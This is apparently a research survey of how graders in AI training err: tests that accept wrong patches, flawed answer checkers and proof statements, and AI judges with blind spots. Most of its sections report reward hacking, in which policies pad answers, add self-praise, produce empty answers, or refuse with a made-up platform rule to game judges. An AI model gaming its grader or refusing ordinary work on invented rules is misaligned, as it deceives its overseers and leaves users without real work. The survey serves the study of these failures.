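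A policy in training could do better or worse than these attackers. Unlike the attacker, it normally sees neither the reference fix nor the tests. Without the reference fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, and nearly a third of its passing patches were the real fix. But training gives a policy many more attempts, each with a reward that shows whether it passed. More attempts also helped the attacker. Over three runs with the reference fix shown, Sonnet 5.5 found a differing patch on 35 of the 49 tasks, although no single run found more than 29.

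A task is hackable if an attacker can find a false positive, but reference error also depends on how often a policy actually produces one. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of this gap arises because the hackable tasks are ones that a model can pass at all, so it is not good evidence of widespread cheating. When Rajan pooled three attacker runs and compared hackable tasks with others that the attacker could pass, only a modest effect remained.

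### Wrong patches in training data

Patches that tests have already rewarded provide a more direct measurement. The SWE-smith team released 5,016 records of agents solving its coding tasks, which it had used to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The team kept a record only if its patch passed the tests. The tests therefore determined which examples the model learned from, much as a reward would, although this was not reinforcement learning.

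Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the reference fixes, after leaving out patches identical to the fix. Of the 873, 61% behaved differently from the fix on at least one input, and 19.4% (169 patches) did so on a case that the issue describes. A model then reviewed those 169 against the issue and judged 60 wrong (6.9% of all those run), 91 harmless (for example, because they returned the same items in another order) and 18 unclear.

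A second model, reviewing the same patches without seeing those verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and judged another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled the cases. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did, so treating every departure from the fix as an error would have penalized the better patch.

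The same procedure gave 5.4% for data from R2E-Gym, another public training set. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a slightly different procedure confirmed 9 wrong patches among 384, or 2.3%. Rajan also produced tests that catch most of the wrong patches found in these audits.

These percentages are shares of the patches that passed and, for the first two data sets, also differed from the reference fix. The reference error defined earlier is an average over everything the policy writes. If a policy passes half its tasks and 6.9% of those passes are wrong, false positives add about 3.5 percentage points to its reference error.

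Estimates of this kind depend heavily on what counts as wrong. For DeepSWE 1.1, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches by five of the highest-scoring models. About 40% gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models screened those patches and both called 47 of them wrong. A stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of the total, which Rajan treats as a lower bound. TestJack, an auditing method that Yao and colleagues published in 2026, rejects 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models and attempts, but 43.5% is close to the 40% Rajan found before review. Much of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% may therefore come from how strictly each audit judges a difference.

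Some test suites were hard to game. Given one attempt with the tests hidden and one with them visible, Sonnet 5.5 found hacks on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks and 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, which covers command-line work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where programs grade scientific outputs such as fitted parameters, an agent with an hour per task failed to game any of the 61 graders it finished attacking. But when Rajan deliberately corrupted the reference outputs for 40 of the benchmark's tasks, five graders accepted some of the corrupted versions.

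### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also require something the task never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found at least 59.4% of these tasks have tests that reject correct solutions.

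In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working patch that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in one function with a single change, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

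The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are probably common among those. But the 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, so even if the other 418 had no such fault, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%.

Faults like these belong to the grader's error on ideal behaviour in the three-part split of the loss given earlier. A policy can outscore the ideal one if it has learned what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later releases, so its reward depended on recalling the project's history as well as on fixing the bug.

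OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Many of the faults are again unstated requirements, but the engineers who reviewed the tasks also named tests that check too little as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Both kinds of error arise because developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check that particular change, often after a long discussion, and don't mean them to define every acceptable solution.

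Repairing the suites by hand has not stopped them from accepting wrong patches. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version. Rajan then searched for wrong patches that would pass on a sample of 100 repaired and surviving tasks, and found them for 23. Adding tests can also replace this error with the opposite one, rejecting correct patches. Of the new tests that a model wrote for Rajan's first audit, 61.9% failed on the reference fix.

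### Patches that pass but that nobody would merge

Some qualities of code are hard to test. A patch can work but duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions or lack documentation. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, may refuse to *merge* such a patch into the main code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) is an early comparison of test results with human review. METR, which evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as submitted, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly implement the core of the task. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to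 bring a passing patch up to standard, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work typically took.

That sample was very small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so a maintainer's verdict is a noisy second reference. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this.

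After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the tests' pass rates, or 34.9 points without the adjustment. Some rejections were for poor code quality. Others were for functional errors that better tests might have caught, where the patch broke other code or failed to resolve the issue. The reasons for rejection varied by model. GPT-5's patches had markedly worse code quality than those of Anthropic's models, while the step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality.

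METR also checked for the opposite error by giving maintainers some patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid patches for only 1 of 27 issues. That rate is much lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI looked only at tasks that a model kept failing, and 27 issues are too few to establish the rate for the whole benchmark.

The study probably made the patches look worse than they would in normal use. The models had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally run. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault among the passing patches in the earlier study.

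These refusals count as reference error if the designers want a model that can contribute to large shared projects. Training on tests alone does not directly reward the model for learning such a project's conventions.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that includes such qualities in the grade. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers write tasks for their own projects and list what a patch needs before they would merge it. Some criteria are *blockers*, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria the patch meets. Tests and other automated checks cover correctness, formatting and the size of the change, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. A language model can also adapt the tests to a solution's function names or error messages,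 so that they don't reject valid solutions over superficial details.

One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output is the same as the preferred solution's, so a test that compares output gives both the same result. But if someone later changes where the function sends its messages, only the first line of the warning will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch fails.

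Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds broader tasks and more demanding criteria. Some of the criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. At its launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. On the previous version, the two models had scored 54.6% and 53.3%.

These scores don't measure how often a maintainer would merge a patch, or the reference error of ordinary tests. The new tasks are larger as well as more strictly graded, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, so a low score also reflects fitting error. A language model grades some of the criteria, and its errors affect the scores too. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people evaluate coding agents. During its quality control, reviewers frequently found subtle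 faults in the changes that projects had originally merged, and the final reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of the tasks. Audits that treat the developers' fix as correct will inherit such faults.

### Answer checkers and proof checkers

The usual grader for mathematics problems is a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. Unlike a thin test suite, it errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, rule-based checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept a mathematics answer, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. For general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these had failed because of their language, formatting or notation. A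 checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". False acceptances are rarer, but one checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the stored answer is 10,000 or more.

Proof checkers give a much stronger guarantee than tests, which cover only a sample of cases. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the *kernel* verifies every step of a proof, so an accepted proof covers all the cases in the theorem. But the kernel checks the proof against a formal statement, and someone has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the translation contains contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and a valid proof is no evidence about the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs that lists 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were vacuous,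 which lets a model score without solving the problem, and others were impossible to prove, which makes every honest attempt fail. Automating the translation doesn't remove the difficulty. When one system translated answers into formal statements before proving them, about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

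## AI judges as the grader: errors in the judge and errors in the rubric

When an AI judge scores answers against a rubric, reference error can arise because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric misstates what the designers want. One medical rubric, for example, requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. If an answer says only that blood volume rises and the judge gives credit anyway, the judge has misapplied the rubric. If another answer states the fact correctly but recommends a dangerous drug dose, and no criterion covers doses, the judge can apply the rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer.

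Let S(π) be the average score that a policy's outputs would get from a judge that applied every criterion correctly. The reference error on those outputs then splits into two parts:

G(π) − T(π) = [G(π) − S(π)] + [S(π) − T(π)]

The first bracket is the judge's error and the second is the rubric's. A more accurate judge can reduce only the first. The two errors are harder to separate in practice, because some criteria are too vague to have a correct verdict. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of judges' verdicts on single criteria, found that judges consistently struggle to decide whether a response maintains an assigned persona, partly because the right verdict is often unclear.

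### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied both layers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge marks each criterion k as met (gₖ = 1) or not met (gₖ = 0), and the reward is

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|

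A positive weight wₖ means the answer should do what the criterion describes, and a negative weight means it should avoid it. With weights of 5, 4 and −1, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault in the third gets (5 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.6. In the team's training data every weight is positive, so the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

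The second reference was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The team first compared possible training judges against the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained policy's answers, then picked a weak judge and a strong one.

| Training judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Accepts, panel rejects | Rejects, panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
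| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each row adds up to about 100%, so these are shares of all verdicts, not false-positive and false-negative rates in the sense used earlier. Both judges lean towards accepting. The strong judge costs substantially more to run, which is one reason weak judges remain common in training.

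### Credit that the panel rejects

To separate real improvement from the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at *newly credited* criteria, which the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but had marked as unmet at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

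If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three models on the panel reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two models reject doesn't count, so the measure is conservative.

During training under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit was for criteria that the panel thought the answers did not meet. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the policies had 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the medical rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

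The policy trained with the weak judge still improved overall. On the medical questions, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316 on HealthBench.

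The exploitation rate leaves out everything the judge was already crediting, so it is not the same as the reference error. It can also include some chance variation, because a policy's answers vary from one checkpoint to the next and a few criteria will switch from unmet to met even if the policy has learned nothing. I think this may account for part of the steady 15% to 28% rate under the strong judge. The rise under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation, especially because HealthBench scores fell during the same run.

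The team used language models to describe 53,447 of these false credits and classify them by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unsaid, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general topic match instead of the specific claim. The weak judge produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both.

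Judges can also be too strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for not explicitly calling a filter a necessary safeguard, although the answer described the filter properly. *RubricCraft* (2026) treats the material that the judge receives as a separate source of grading error. Gupta and Joshi report that the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% on the harder half of RubricEval's disputed verdicts, where guessing would give 50%.

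Researchers can measure a judge's error on mathematics problems without a second AI judge, because the right answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, using rewards from judges that saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. In one case, the share of a trained model's answers to unseen problems that a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Reference error therefore grew from 24 to 66 percentage points. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

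The larger judge passed a solution with an obvious mistake: every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded the same policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy ended at 32%, so the smaller judge probably explains why accuracy fell but not why it failed to improve.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

The panel needs three calls to frontier models for every criterion, question and checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only the policy and the rubric, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in its instructions and without it. The gap is

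Δ = average of [ℓ(answer without the rubric) − ℓ(answer with the rubric)]

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Δ is normally negative. The closer it gets to zero, the more the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can read the criteria.

This works because the policy is much better at following a rubric than at guessing one. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the medical rubrics, while no policy in the weak-judge run scored above 0.38 without them. In the four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, both peaked in mid-training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end, so a team tracking Δ could have stopped training at about the right time without using a panel.

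However, the gap can signal only errors in the judge. It is measured against the policy's own rubric-following answers, so if the rubric rewards padding, a policy that learns to pad will seem to be improving.

### Following the rubric and getting worse

For the second layer, the team had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. Removing the rubric therefore reversed their preference on most prompts.

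The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Overall quality still fell less under the strong judge than under the weak one. It fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

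The rubric-free verdict isn't neutral, though. The judges were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those are sensible instructions for medical advice, but they describe almost exactly the fault that the trained policy had developed. The 78.4% is a preference under another written specification and isn't based on human ratings. It shows that the rubric left out things many designers would care about, but it doesn't measure T.

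Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something. This imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead.

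The policy changed as this explanation predicts. The share of "include" criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given prompt, answers that met more "include" criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the *proportion* of claims that were false hardly changed with the rubric score. Longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims.

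This evidence is correlational because the team did not retrain the policy with differently balanced rubrics. They also trained each configuration only once. As further support, they cite HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on correctness and avoidance and the trained policy's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. I don't find this convincing because the policy was not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges did not see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall. Differences between the two sets of questions are a more likely reason.

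Rubrics can also miss a key constraint or be irrelevant, contradictory, ambiguous or over-constrained, according to *C2* (2026). In *RubricBench* (2026), which compares model-written rubrics with human-written ones, the best automatic method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria. In one example, the user asks for a program that handles all cases, which is impossible. The human rubric requires the answer to state this limit. The model's rubric instead checks for details such as specific libraries, so it accepts an answer that falsely appears complete and rejects an honest one. Better source material improves rubrics. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubrics' authors had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not.

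### Answers that fool the reference as well

All these measurements depend on the second reference being right where the training judge is wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where both were wrong. They used GPT-OSS-120B, which was also Mahmoud's strong training judge, as a "gold-standard" judge to score answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores and used those judges to train policies. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

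Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually gamed it. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell. Larger training judges only delayed the fall. Judging by the scores alone, reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained with them also approached 9, but their gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

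The team then read the answers. One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was asked for 350 words on habits to change to become successful. Its answer was a refusal, which claimed that the platform's rules forbade writing text. The answer also included a marker suggesting it had ended, praise for the refusal, and a made-up rule banning this exact request. The team found the same strategy in all 100 or so examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target it, but the judge still gave such answers high scores.

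The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on harder prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on harder prompts. Its answers included invented requirements that the answers met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

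When one AI judge is used to check another, subtracting their scores reveals only the errors they don't share. If both give a useless refusal a 9, the difference is zero, and so is the apparent reference error. Liu and colleagues also found that the result depended on how they trained the reasoning judges. The successful ones had first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Without that step, policies again gamed the training judge and scored poorly with the gold-standard one. The small judges may have picked up the gold-standard judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so the same answers fooled both.

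Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict any of these problems. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did, at 87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet training against the 14-billion judge produced policies that the gold-standard judge rated poorly, and training against the 4-billion judge produced the policy with the fake refusals. Giving the larger judge rubrics written by the gold-standard judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but policies still gamed it.

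### Judges that make the same mistakes

A panel of several models would be a stronger check if its members made independent errors. To measure how far they do, researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of judges' errors and convert the average, ρ, into an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of n judges counts as n judges if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and as one judge if they always err together (ρ = 1).

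*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their labels with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. The panel was no better than its best member, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

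People disagree about many of those items, and the task differs from grading a long answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on a more relevant task, choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company did, and correcting for the difficulty of each item barely changed the result.

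Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are also fairly accurate.

Changing the kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of grader. A policy can also share mistakes with its judge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models graded other models' answers by comparing them with their own. They overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that matches its own. DeepSeek's arrangement, in which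 one network is both policy and judge, would be an extreme case.

These results also apply to the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which had three frontier models from different companies too. If the panel shares some of a training judge's false positives, the reported exploitation rate is too low. If its members are all too strict in the same way, the rate is too high, and requiring unanimity doesn't remove the error. The team checked the panel against medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 verdicts per field. On a measure that weights passes and fails equally, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, about as well as human experts agree with one another on similar tasks.

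But the strong training judge scored 80 in both fields, level with the panel, while the weak judge scored 76 and 75. The experts' verdicts are therefore evidence that the weak judge is worse. They don't show that the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong judge, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

### Which of a judge's weaknesses a policy finds

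A judge may have many weaknesses, and a policy in training won't find all of them. Observing the process in an ordinary run is difficult because the judge's biases are unknown and mixed together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built an environment called CHERRL in which they add a known bias to the reward:

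biased reward = clean reward + α × b

An ordinary judge using a rubric gives the clean reward. A second judge checks for one feature and sets b to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so the feature was worth half a point. The four features were certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The team tested each one with a 4-billion-parameter policy on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

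The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the onset, the training step at which the biased reward had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with a high clean score in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers with a high clean score, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

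| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each dataset, the policy adopted features sooner when they correlated more strongly with good answers. When a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made them good. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so early training discouraged it, but the policy eventually adopted it. The pattern also held when the team changed α to 0.3 or 1.0, though it is based on only three exploited biases per dataset. The policy never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because answers with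 those features are rare there and it had little chance to discover the bonus.

Most features spread quickly after their onset, but the format took much longer. When asked to use each feature, the untrained policy succeeded at least 95% of the time with the words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% with the format.

The damage was easy to miss when an AI judge did the evaluation. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias, the policy scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without a bias. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the biased policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The CHERRL team suspects that the exploits happen to match that judge's preferences.

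CHERRL's biases are artificial, and every answer with the feature earns the same bonus. Real weaknesses are less consistent. AI judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", and how often they do so varies widely between judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which of these patterns a policy will exploit. They multiplied how often the starting policy writes each pattern by how often the judge accepts it. The product, which they call *exposure*, is the expected rate of false rewards at the start of training. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time would earn about three false rewards in a step of 256 answers, while one that appears in 0.5% of answers with 90% acceptance would earn about one.

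Lyu and colleagues found only 19 such cases in 174,760 answers from an ordinary policy, and policies without special preparation exploited none of the patterns within 300 steps. The team therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 patterns at various low rates and ran GRPO against seven judges. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, so an audit of the judge alone would have picked the wrong weakness half the time.

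A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test can still be easier to exploit. One judge was right 97.9% of the time on such a test, and the other, the model it was built from, was right 93.3% of the time. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted the empty patterns more often. Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy seldom solved. On such problems, an empty answer may be the only one in its group to get a reward, so its advantage is very large.

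Exposure predicts only the first exploit because it describes the policy before training. In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often overtook the first. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, its reward is close to the group average. If the policy still occasionally writes the second pattern, those answers get a higher reward.

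## What happens to reference error as training reduces fitting error

Reference error is an average over the policy's outputs, so it can change during training even if the grader stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without a reference answer, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Training also changes the answers a grader receives, and it favours those that score well.

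Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), when the usual grader was a learned reward model. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model in place of human preferences and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a policy against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. They could predict the gap between the two scores from how much the policy's output probabilities had changed from their starting point.

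Results were more varied in later experiments with pass/fail graders. Depending on the kind of error, reducing fitting error can shrink the share of false positives, leave it roughly constant or raise it to nearly 100%.

### Random errors

In the simplest case, the grader's mistakes are random: every wrong output has the same chance of passing, and every right output has the same chance of failing. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, and let truth be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong output passes with probability ρ⁺, so that is its expected reward. A right output passes unless the grader wrongly rejects it, so its expected reward is 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both cases:

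E[reward | truth] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × truth

The factor in brackets, known as Youden's index or J, is the average reward for a right output minus the average reward for a wrong one. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a coin toss. If J is negative, wrong outputs get more reward on average than right ones. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, right outputs get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones get 0.2, so J is 0.7.

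Averaging the formula over everything the policy writes gives

G(π) = ρ⁺ + J × T(π)

Training pushes G up. When J is positive, G can rise only if T rises, so the policy learns. When J is negative, G can rise only if T falls, so the policy gets worse. When J is zero, G is the same whatever the policy does, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast this happens in an idealised version of GRPO. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

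rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor other than J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so p eventually shrinks to zero for any positive J, however small. As long as J stays positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where p ends up. With J = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. Under this formula, a policy that never solves a problem (p = 1) cannot start learning it.

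False negatives slow learning especially late in training. Without them, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps. With them, it falls only in proportion to 1/t, so cutting the share to a hundredth takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times as many.

Reference error can even change sign while both error rates stay fixed. Suppose that ρ⁺ is 20%, ρ⁻ is 10%, and training raises true success from 30% to 90%:

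| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| True success, T | 30% | 90% |
| Score under the grader, G | 41% | 83% |
| Fitting error (the best possible score is 90%) | 49 points | 7 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 14% | 2% |
| Right outputs rejected | 3% | 9% |
| Reference error, G − T | +11 points | −7 points |

The grader overstates the policy's success at the start of training and understates it at the end. False positives become rarer because the policy writes fewer wrong answers for the grader to accept.

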